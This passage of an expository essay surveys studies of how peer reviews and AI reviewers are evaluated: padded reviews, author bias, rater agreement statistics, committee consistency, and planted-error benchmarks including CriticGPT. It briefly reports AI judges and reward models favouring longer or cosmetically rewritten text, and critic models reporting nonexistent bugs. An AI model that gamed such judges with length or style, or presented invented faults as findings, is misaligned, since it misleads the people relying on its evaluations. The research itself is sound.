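An editor might recognize empty comments and mark them down, regardless of the form's instructions. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested this at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. They took ten reviews, each of a different paper, and lengthened them by hand without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other parts of the review, copied text from the paper's abstract, turned headings into introductory sentences and wrote out multiple-choice answers already given elsewhere on the form. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

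An earlier version of the study, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), prints two of the padded reviews in full. In one, an objection begins with the added words "The first weakness of the paper concerns the fact that" and is otherwise unchanged.

The evaluators were 458 people who had reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference and had some expertise in the subject. Each saw a paper and one review of it, randomly chosen to be either the original or the padded version. They did not know that the study was about length. They gave the review an overall score from 1 to 7 and rated how strongly they agreed, from −2 to 2, that it showed understanding of the paper, covered everything required, supported its points and was constructive. The lowest overall score was explicitly for a generic or dismissive review, as on the later ICML scale.

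The padded reviews averaged 4.29 overall and the originals 3.73. Goldberg and colleagues also compared every score for a padded review with every score for its original:

τ = (pairs in which the padded version scored higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

If padding made no difference, τ would be 0.5. It was 0.64 for the overall score, which means that the padded version would win 64 percent of such comparisons if a coin toss settled ties. Every criterion rose as well:

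| Rating | Rise in average score | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Understanding (5-point scale) | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Substantiation (5-point scale) | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 0.37 | 0.60 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Overall scores rose by 0.39 points among people who had served as area chairs, compared with 0.58 among ordinary reviewers.

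The rise in coverage scores is the easiest to defend, because evaluators had to judge whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and some of the padding put the reviewer's existing ratings of these into sentences. The rise in substantiation scores is more worrying. The instructions for this criterion said that objective arguments should be correct and based on the paper's content. The padded reviews had the same arguments and evidence as the originals, so they should not have scored higher on it.

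The trial's evaluators were volunteers whose scores had no consequences, and they might have been more careful if a reviewer's award had depended on them. None had reviewed the paper in question, so they knew less about it than its own reviewers or area chair. The trial shows that raters give some credit for length even when the extra words add nothing, and AI judges and reward models have a similar preference for long text. Length may still be a sign of quality, since a reviewer who has found more problems needs more words to explain them.

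A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 shows why this matters for research on AI assistance. It covered 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to let reviewers use language models for limited purposes. The organisers randomly assigned a tenth of these papers to reviewers who had to work without AI. Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on decisions, as the conference accepted 27.0 percent of the reassigned papers and 26.5 percent of the rest. But when reviewers were allowed to use AI, their reviews were about 7 percent longer and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers built this scale by comparing each rating with the same chair's other ratings.

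Length may account for much of this small advantage. Across papers, an extra 1,000 characters went with a rating about 0.20 points higher, so the 250 extra characters under the looser rules would correspond to a gain of 0.05. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage fell from 0.08 to 0.04. They also randomly assigned some reviewers to one set of rules or the other and compared their reviews of the same papers. Reviews under the looser rules were again longer, but the ratings did not differ. Unlike the padding trial, neither comparison shows that length itself raised the ratings, because reviewers with more to say also write more. Kim and colleagues warn that AI-written reviews may look better to area chairs without containing more accurate or useful information.

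### Authors prefer favourable reviews

Authors know their own paper best, so they should be good judges of whether a criticism is right, but they also want the paper accepted. To separate these two influences on authors' ratings, Goldberg and colleagues looked for authors who had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They kept only the 418 pairs in which the two reviews were similar in length and people other than the authors had rated them within a point of each other.

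Authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average on the 7-point scale, about two and a half times the effect of padding. They also rated it higher on each of the four criteria, including by 1.28 points on a 5-point scale for substantiation. Ratings from non-authors showed no strong trend with how favourable a review was.

Some of this gap might come from authors knowing their own papers better, not from self-interest. If a reviewer recommends rejection because of a misreading, the authors will notice it, but an outsider may not. Goldberg and colleagues used outsiders' ratings as a stand-in for a review's true quality, and the padding trial shows that outsiders can be misled. But misreadings that outsiders missed seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the authors also found the unfavourable reviews much less constructive. Researchers who ask authors to compare AI and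 human reviews therefore need to account for how favourable each review was, because a model that criticised every paper gently could otherwise be rated higher without finding more problems.

### How far raters agree

In the full NeurIPS study, 7,740 people gave 24,638 ratings to 9,870 reviews. Goldberg and colleagues checked how often two people who had rated the same two reviews put them in opposite orders. Leaving out ties, they did so in 28 to 32 percent of comparisons, depending on the criterion, which is about as often as reviewers of papers disagree. Random scoring would give 50 percent.

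The researchers also split each rating into three parts: the quality of the review, the rater's general leniency or harshness, and a remainder specific to that rater and review. Relative to a quality variance of 1, they estimated the variance among area chairs at 0.458 for leniency and 1.467 for the remainder. Quality therefore accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.458 + 1.467), or about 34 percent, of the variation in single ratings by area chairs. For authors, whose leniency varies more, the figure is about 31 percent.

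Averaging the ratings of several people helps, because their quirks partly cancel out. With n area chairs per review, the share due to quality becomes

1 / (1 + 1.925/n),

which is about 51 percent for two chairs and 68 percent for four. But "quality" in this calculation is only whatever raters have in common. If they all tend to favour long reviews, the calculation counts that preference as quality, and averaging more ratings will not remove it.

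Raters do seem to share some appreciation of substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which editors rated reviews of an invented manuscript with deliberate flaws. The editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviewers who had reported more of the flaws.

Grading single criticisms might produce better agreement than rating whole reviews, but the measured level of agreement depends on the statistic used. In the *Nature* study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists independently graded 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.28, while Gwet's AC1, which also allows for chance agreement, was 0.82. By the usual labels, that kappa is "fair" agreement and that AC1 is "almost perfect" agreement, although both were calculated from the same grades.

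Both statistics use the formula

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

but they estimate chance agreement differently. For kappa, chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each handed out grades at random, at their usual rates. The published figures imply that each grader called about 89 percent of the criticisms correct. Two people doing that at random would both say "correct" 0.89 × 0.89, or 79 percent, of the time, and both say "not correct" 0.11 × 0.11, or 1 percent, of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.80. That leaves room for an improvement of only 0.20, and the graders achieved about 0.06 of it, which gives a kappa of 0.28.

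AC1 rests on the idea that graders guess only when a case is hard to judge, and that such cases must be rare if nearly all grades are the same. With two possible grades, its chance agreement is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.20. AC1 is therefore (0.858 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.82.

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be very low when one grade is much more common than the other, even if graders rarely disagree. This is a well-known drawback of kappa, but the low figure also reflects something real. If both graders rejected the same share of criticisms, their grades for every 100 criticisms must have looked roughly like this:

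| | Second grader: correct | Second grader: not correct |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: correct | 82 | 7 |
| First grader: not correct | 7 | 4 |

The two expert graders agreed on 86 of the 100 criticisms, but 82 of those were ones they both accepted. When one grader rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only 4 times in 11. AC1 fairly summarizes how often the graders gave the same answer, but kappa is more informative for anyone who wants to know which criticisms are false, because it shows how little the graders agreed about those.

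The experts agreed more about AI reviewers' criticisms (kappa 0.47) than about human reviewers' criticisms (kappa 0.12). The same reconstruction suggests that when one expert rejected an AI criticism, the other also rejected it about half the time, compared with about a fifth for human criticisms. One possible reason is that the AI reviewers had to quote the passages they objected to, which makes a misreading easier to confirm.

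Experts agreed much less often about significance. They gave the same one of three grades to only 59.9 percent of the 743 criticisms for which their grades could be compared. Kappa was still 0.31, slightly higher than for correctness, because the grades were more evenly spread and chance agreement was only about 0.42. Comparing the two kappas alone would therefore miss the drop in matching grades. AC1 was 0.44. On whether a criticism had enough evidence, experts agreed 88.0 percent of the time. Kappa was only 0.12, again because nearly all the grades were positive, while AC1 was 0.86.

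Kim and colleagues gave their graders written guidelines but no training session, and practice on shared examples might have brought their grades closer together. Better definitions and worked examples increased agreement among the people who labelled lazy thinking in reviews. Some disagreement would probably remain, because significance depends on what a grader thinks the paper is for. Two experts can agree that the tutoring-app study has no scores from before the trial but differ on how much this matters, if one reads the paper as proof that the app works and the other as a first look at whether pupils will use it.

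## If competent reviewers disagree, what does agreement show?

Researchers can also evaluate an AI reviewer by comparing its scores with human reviewers' scores, or by checking whether it would have accepted the same papers as the conference, without asking anyone to rate its reviews. Both methods use the human verdict as the standard. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers tested how stable that verdict is by having two separate committees judge the same papers.

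### Two committees for the same paper

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back on the 2014 experiment they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They split the reviewers into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Cortes had predicted that the committees would disagree on 25 percent of these papers, and Lawrence had predicted 20 percent. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 percent. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other rejected 21 of those.

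By 2021 the conference received more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers complained that its decisions had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report a larger experiment with 882 papers. Each paper went to two area chairs with separate sets of reviewers, none of whom knew that a second committee was judging it. They reached these decisions:

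| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 107 + 96 = 203 papers. People describe this result in two ways that sound contradictory:

- As a share of all papers, it is 203 / 882, or 23.0 percent.
- As a share of all acceptances, it is 203 / (206 + 195), or 50.6 percent.

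The 23 percent disagreement rate looks reassuring mainly because both committees turned down 580 papers, including 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The 50.6 percent matters more to an author whose paper got in, because another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

If each committee had accepted papers at random, at the same average rate of 22.7 percent, they would have disagreed on 35.1 percent of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees got about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.34). Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that the process had become noisier since 2014.

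They also showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48 percent of the answers, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee, and in the remaining 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. Some committees had disagreed about how much a paper contributed or how serious its limitations were. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The 23 percent therefore includes both mistakes, such as accepting a paper because the committee overlooked a broken proof, and differences in enthusiasm for borderline papers, which may not be mistakes.

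### Matching a human verdict is a weak test

A reviewer who reads none of the papers can agree with a committee about as often as another committee does. The 2021 committees rejected 77.3 percent of papers on average, so a reviewer who rejected every paper unread would have agreed with them just as often. The two committees agreed with each other 77.0 percent of the time. Kappa and other measures that adjust for the acceptance rate would detect this strategy, but they would not detect a reviewer who had merely learned which kinds of paper conferences tend to accept.

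Scores carry more information than decisions, but they vary too. Cortes and Lawrence split scores from the 2014 conference into shared quality, reviewer leniency and individual opinion, much as Goldberg and colleagues later did with ratings of reviews. After removing leniency, they found a variance of 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for individual opinion, so individual opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variance in scores.

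Even the shared half may not measure what a conference wants. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the average scores of 414 accepted papers and their citation counts. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's influence, and because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, any correlation among them is harder to detect.

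Current models can beat individual human reviewers at predicting other humans' ratings. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 that had three public reviews each. The correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. On a sample of 99 papers, the correlation was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for a single human reviewer. On another sample, it was 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.14 for a single human reviewer.

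These correlations use the percentile at which each model placed a paper. Guo also compared GPT-6 Astra's ratings and percentiles with ICLR 2026 decisions. Using its ratings, the model ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Using its percentiles, it did so 72 percent of the time. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the model could not tell good papers from bad ones.

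Neither scale shows what a model's criticisms are like. Kim and colleagues say they had scientists grade individual criticisms because earlier evaluations of AI reviewers relied mostly on scores and decisions. Two reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons. One might reject the tutoring-app paper because of B, the point about differences between the schools, and another because of D, the false claim that the pupils' ages are missing. Only the first has given the editor a good reason. Two reviewers can also both raise B but reach opposite verdicts, if one considers the flaw fatal and the other thinks the study is still a useful first look. In the 2021 experiment, committees disagreed in two cases about whether a flaw was fatal.

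### A consistent reviewer can be consistently wrong

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A program that printed Criticism A, "More experiments and baselines would strengthen the paper", for every manuscript would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because the sentence would give authors no information about their own papers. Cortes and Lawrence give a similar example, in which two committees that choose papers by counting their references always agree but don't make correct decisions.

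Cortes and Lawrence even see some value in inconsistency. If reviewers make mistakes, it may be better that they make different ones, because otherwise every committee might reject the same unusual kind of paper. Shared mistakes are a serious concern for AI reviewing, since one model could review every paper at a conference.

An AI reviewer often gives a slightly different score when it reads the same paper again. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5 percent of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30 percent. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5 to 100 percent of papers.

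Voss is too harsh in considering it a basic failure if a reviewer's score for the same paper moves from 6 to 7 within a week. Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If each run were independent, a model that gave its usual score 94.5 percent of the time would meet it for only about 57 percent of papers (0.945¹⁰). Human reviewers of the same paper differ far more than this, but that comparison makes the model look more consistent than it should, because the human scores come from different people, not from one person reading a paper twice.

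More consistent scores aren't necessarily better. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), which compares six AI reviewers on 150 papers, reports that one of the steadiest, Jev, changed its rating on a second review in only 5 percent of cases. But when the papers carried a "No AI" statement, Jev rated 99 percent of them "weak accept" or higher. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4 percent of its submissions.

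A team led by the University of Cambridge had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. The models chose the same degree class as the human markers only about half the time (University of Cambridge, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*). Yet when the team submitted the same essay repeatedly, the marks hardly changed (Zhang, 2026, *AI与人*). The models marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high, and gave better marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. Human markers also disagree with each other, so a mismatch with one of them does not prove that a model was wrong. But repeated marking can't reveal a consistent bias, such as a preference for complex sentences.

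Averaging several scores from the same model does not remove such a bias either. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an older model that rarely scored weak papers low enough to reject them. Averaging up to five ratings per paper made the scores less noisy, but their agreement with the real decisions stayed at a kappa of about 0.05 because all the ratings were too generous.

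Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested whether AI scores respond to style. They gave a language model a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The changes were cosmetic, but AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average. Clearer writing may deserve some credit, but the higher scores don't indicate stronger evidence.

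Consistency also depends on what researchers count. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents work on open scientific problems and AI judges grade the results against detailed rubrics. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual rubric points, scoring 94.9 percent against 89.7 percent on the rubric written for each research direction. But its overall grade was the same in all four runs for only 57.7 percent of submissions, compared with 86.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Claude's answers varied less often overall, but more often on the points that decided whether a submission passed. Reviewers can likewise agree on ten small faults and disagree on the one that decides whether a paper is accepted.

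### Why some agreement is still necessary

Peer review has no answer key, so other experts' judgement is often the only check on a criticism. If a reviewer insists that a proof is wrong and every other specialist who examines the objection finds the proof sound, the reviewer is probably mistaken. An evaluation method that ignored agreement altogether could not distinguish an original criticism from an eccentric one.

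Experts who do not raise a criticism may still accept it when they see it. Kim and colleagues found that only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. Yet when two scientists graded the same criticism, they usually both accepted it as correct. Reviewers have limited time and choose what to mention, so a reviewer not raising a point is weak evidence against it.

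In the same study, graders accepted as correct 84.4 percent of the AI criticisms that at least one human reviewer had also raised and 81.8 percent of those that no human had raised, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged the shared criticisms important somewhat more often. For these AI reviewers, independent agreement with a human was little evidence that a criticism was correct and slightly better evidence that it was important.

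Agreement is stronger evidence when the reviewers could have made different mistakes. Two models trained on similar text might both repeat a common misconception. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a larger study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who tested eight models from different companies on 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. An editor who counted eight similar scores as eight separate confirmations would greatly overestimate how much evidence they provide.

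In another part of the study, nine AI models acted as the deciding editor. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read the original human reviews. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the conference based its decisions on those human reviews.

### How much do reviewers' criticisms overlap?

Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers made the same criticism. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and had GPT-5.4 decide whether each pair made the same claim about the same target. The model's answers matched human labels for 92.7 percent of 164 test pairs, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for its error rate. About 3 percent of pairs from two human reviewers matched, compared with 5 percent for a human and an AI reviewer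 and 21 percent for two AI reviewers.

The 3 percent match rate is compatible with reviewers sharing a quarter of their criticisms. If two reviewers raise eight points each, there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs. Two shared points would be 3 percent of those pairs but 25 percent of each reviewer's points.

Review length affects this comparison. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The AI reviewers wrote about four on average, while the human reviewers wrote about nine. If two reviewers raise four points each and share one, they share a quarter of their points, but only 1 of the 16 possible pairs of points matches, or 6 percent. The limit can therefore explain some, but probably not most, of the gap between 3 and 21 percent.

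A panel of three AI reviewers criticised 83 percent of the targets that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46 percent of the human reviewers' criticisms. In the tutoring-app paper, a human reviewer might say that the 8-point gain could come from differences between the schools, while an AI reviewer says that 60 pupils are too few to establish it. Both criticisms target the paper's main conclusion, but the authors would have to respond to them differently. Counting only shared targets would greatly overstate how well the AI panel could replace the human one.

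Adding more AI reviewers also brings less new criticism than one might expect. A single AI reviewer covered about 27 percent of a human's criticisms, and a panel of three covered 46 percent. Three independent reviewers would have covered about 61 percent (1 − 0.73³) if every criticism were equally easy to find. Some criticisms are more obvious than others, so even independent reviewers would fall short of that figure, but the panel's result is consistent with the large overlap between its members. However, replacing one human reviewer on a panel with an AI reviewer hardly reduced the variety of criticisms.

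Human reviewers' low overlap is an old finding. In 1990, Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg reported that two reviewers of a paper usually had no critical point in common. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, cites their work and shows that overlap has recently increased. Gusev had GPT-6 Luna list the problems raised in each review and group those that described the same fault in the same part of the paper. For two reviews, A and B, overlap is

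(problems raised in both A and B) / (problems raised in the shorter list).

At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. Reviews did not become shorter, but a third review raised an average of 5.46 problems that the first two had not, down from 6.12. Repeating the analysis on a smaller sample with three other models showed an increase each time.

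Reviewers' use of AI probably explains part of the change. Gusev ran software that detects AI text and compared reviews of the same paper. For 2026 and 2027, pairs of flagged reviews overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than pairs of unflagged ones. Similar wording, which could make criticisms easier to match, probably explains little of that gap, because overlap rose by less than one percentage point when Gusev had a model rewrite human reviews without changing their criticisms. But the software also flags many human reviews that a model has only polished, so a flag doesn't show whether the reviewer or the model thought of a criticism.

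Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. AI use that the detector missed could explain this, but so could a change to ICLR's review form. For 2027 the form asked for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have led more reviewers to focus on the same serious faults. That would be an improvement, since authors and editors benefit when several reviewers independently notice a fatal flaw. The new form can't explain the gap between flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper, because all reviewers in a given year used the same form.

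The increase also doesn't seem to come from stock complaints about clarity, novelty or reproducibility. When Gusev left those out, overlap still rose from 11.9 to 21.9 percent.

### Similar reviews of different papers

Comparing reviews of different papers can help identify generic criticism by showing which comments recur from paper to paper. It works like a large-scale version of the substitution test, which checks whether a comment would fit another paper equally well. Overlap between reviews of one paper can't identify generic criticism, because two reviewers who make the same generic comment agree just as much as two who make the same specific one.

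Baumann and colleagues made both comparisons. They had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, used another model to convert each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 when written by people and 0.882 when written by AI agents. For reviews of different papers, the averages were 0.470 for people, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's reviews therefore varied less from paper to paper than the human reviews did.

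Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself. The AI figures come from comparing reviews by a single model, which tends to keep the same format and style, while the human figure comes from comparing reviews by many people with different habits. Comparing one person's reviews of several papers would be fairer. Among reviews that ICLR actually received, which came from people using different models and instructions, the gap was much smaller, with an average similarity of 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for all others. But the difference grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so it is not limited to polite introductions and summaries.

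They also looked for repeated phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, and "if not, can you comment on" in GPT-5.1's reviews of 13.3 percent. The most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1 percent of papers. A criticism with a stock opening can still be specific to the paper. "How does the method handle other kinds of data?" would fit almost any machine-learning paper, but "How does the method handle pupils who had already used the app at home?" would make sense for very few.

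## Can a critique be judged by the errors it finds and the fixes it leads to?

Ratings and agreement both depend on what people think of a review. Researchers can avoid much of this dependence with two tests that give no credit for a courteous tone or a professional format. They can plant errors in a piece of work and count how many a reviewer reports, or they can give the critique to someone who revises the work and check whether the revision is better.

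### Errors planted for human reviewers

Medical journals ran the best-known early experiments. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues described sending an invented report of a migraine drug trial, containing 10 major and 13 minor errors, to reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 people who reviewed it found about a third of the major errors, and roughly two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

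In the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported a similar experiment at the *BMJ*. They took a paper the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

In a larger study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three reports of clinical trials, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found fewer than three of the major errors in the first report, and training made little difference. They most often noticed a biased procedure for assigning patients to treatments.

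These counts make the reviewers look somewhat worse than they were. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can reasonably recommend rejection and stop looking, but would score only one out of nine on Schroter's papers. Reviewers who recommended acceptance don't have this excuse, and in Baxt's experiment they found only about 17 percent of the major errors.

### AI reviewers on the same papers

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the three papers from the 2008 study to 15 language models. Those papers might have been in the models' training data, so the team also prepared a second set of manuscripts from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked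 every review against a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden.

The human reviewers had found about 27 percent of the errors. According to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the weakest model found 53 percent and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 percent, or 99 percent in the newer papers. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

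Favouritism can't explain the gap between models and people. Both judges come from Anthropic, which also makes the winning model, and AI judges may favour reviews that resemble their own, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94 percent. Memorisation can't explain the gap either, since the models did at least as well on trials from 2026. The comparison's one real weakness is that the human figure describes *BMJ* reviewers from almost two decades ago.

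### The AAAI-26 system

Planted errors can also show which parts of a reviewing system work. The AAAI conference, which supplied an AI review for every main-track paper, tested its system this way. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system produced 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

Software converts each PDF into text, and a language model then examines the paper in five stages: story (how it frames the problem), presentation, evaluations (whether the experiments are sufficient), correctness, and significance compared with earlier work. The model can run code to check calculations during the evaluation and correctness stages, and can search the web for related research during the significance stage. Each stage builds on the findings of the previous ones. The model then drafts a review, checks it for unsupported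 claims and conflicts with the paper, and revises it.

To test this system, Biswas and colleagues took papers from the previous year's conference whose source files were public. They had a language model edit each file to introduce one error from one of the five categories. Software rejected an edit if the passage it was meant to replace did not match the original or if the altered file no longer produced a readable paper. The full system and a model given a single prompt asking for a review each reviewed all 783 resulting papers. Another model judged whether each review identified the planted error.

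| Type of error | Altered papers | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

Every improvement is statistically significant. The benchmark probably overstates the system's advantage somewhat, because the five error categories are also the system's five stages, and other kinds of errors might have narrowed the gap.

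Both approaches did worst on significance. The system's significance stage identified 82 of the 154 errors of this kind, but the final reviews mentioned only 69, so the system dropped at least 13 errors after finding them. This fits a complaint in the conference's survey, where respondents said that the AI reviews gave too much weight to minor issues.

### Errors that matter more and less

Planted errors in the same category can differ in how much damage they do. A wrong number, for example, can be a typo or can overturn the paper's main result. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this damage in 257 papers from AI conferences. They had a language model map each paper, linking its main claims to the secondary claims, evidence and experimental details behind them. They considered an error more serious when fewer links separated the statement containing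 it from a main claim.

In the tutoring-app paper, the claim that the app raised scores by 8 points would be at distance 0. The test scores in section 3 might be one link away, and the brand of tablet the pupils used might be four links away. For each distance on a paper's map, a model made an altered version of the paper by rewriting one passage to contradict the rest. This produced 1,164 altered versions.

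Teo and colleagues also built a review system that reads a paper three times, to outline it, then to take detailed and critical notes, and finally to write the review. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Given four attempts at each paper, it caught more than 70 percent of contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best existing system. Part of this advantage came from the model, because one of the older systems improved considerably when the researchers switched it to Claude.

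All the systems were generally less likely to detect an error the further it was from the main claim. This is encouraging, since a reviewer should notice serious errors first, but it doesn't prove that the systems understood which errors were serious. Authors usually repeat their main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction of that claim conflicts with more of the text and is easier to spot.

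Results also depend heavily on the model and its instructions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers containing a total of 357 planted errors. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. With 978 lines of instructions, Gemini found 37.3 percent, while GPT-5.5's score barely changed.

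The instructions also affected whether a model used its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, an AI agent that could run programs and download papers. With the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without running any calculations. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 programs to check the papers' numbers and equations, and its detection rate rose from 28.8 to 61.0 percent. It still never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, is required to download cited papers, and it found 46.7 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with Claude Code's 26.7 percent. In machine learning this requirement made no clear difference, perhaps because the models' existing knowledge covered that literature better.

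Two small models trained for reviewing did worst. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 reviews submitted to machine-learning conferences, but it found only 1.7 percent of the errors in machine-learning papers. Its small size is probably part of the reason, but training on reviews did not make it good at finding errors.

### Finding more faults and inventing more

Recall is the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds. It needs to be read alongside precision, the share of the reviewer's criticisms that are correct, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every planted error.

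A detection rate doesn't show whether a reviewer's other comments are right. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught the most errors, 71, but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. With reasoning turned off, the same model caught 66 and made 704 comments. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with only 227 comments. Many of the other comments may have been right, because the papers had faults of their own. Litvak did not check them, so we can't tell which of these reviewers an author should prefer.

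Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms by having each system review copies of the papers without planted errors. These copies could still contain genuine mistakes, so AI judges and computer checks assessed whether the clear-cut complaints were false. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were the most likely to be wrong, even though an objection to a specific equation looks rigorous. Among the stronger systems, 30 percent of mathematical complaints were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of general complaints.

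Researchers at OpenAI had already run into the conflict between coverage and precision in 2022, when William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them. This was early evidence that an AI critic could help someone check another model's work.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with a critic model called CriticGPT. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then compared several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it or only sounded convincing. OpenAI used the programmers' overall ratings to train a reward model, which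 it used to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, although the programmers spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. It also reported more nitpicks and more nonexistent bugs. Across the models in the study, those that reported nonexistent bugs more often also caught more real ones. A critic that reports more problems is more likely to include any particular real one, but it also has more chances to be wrong.

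McAleese and colleagues turned this conflict into a setting. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised,

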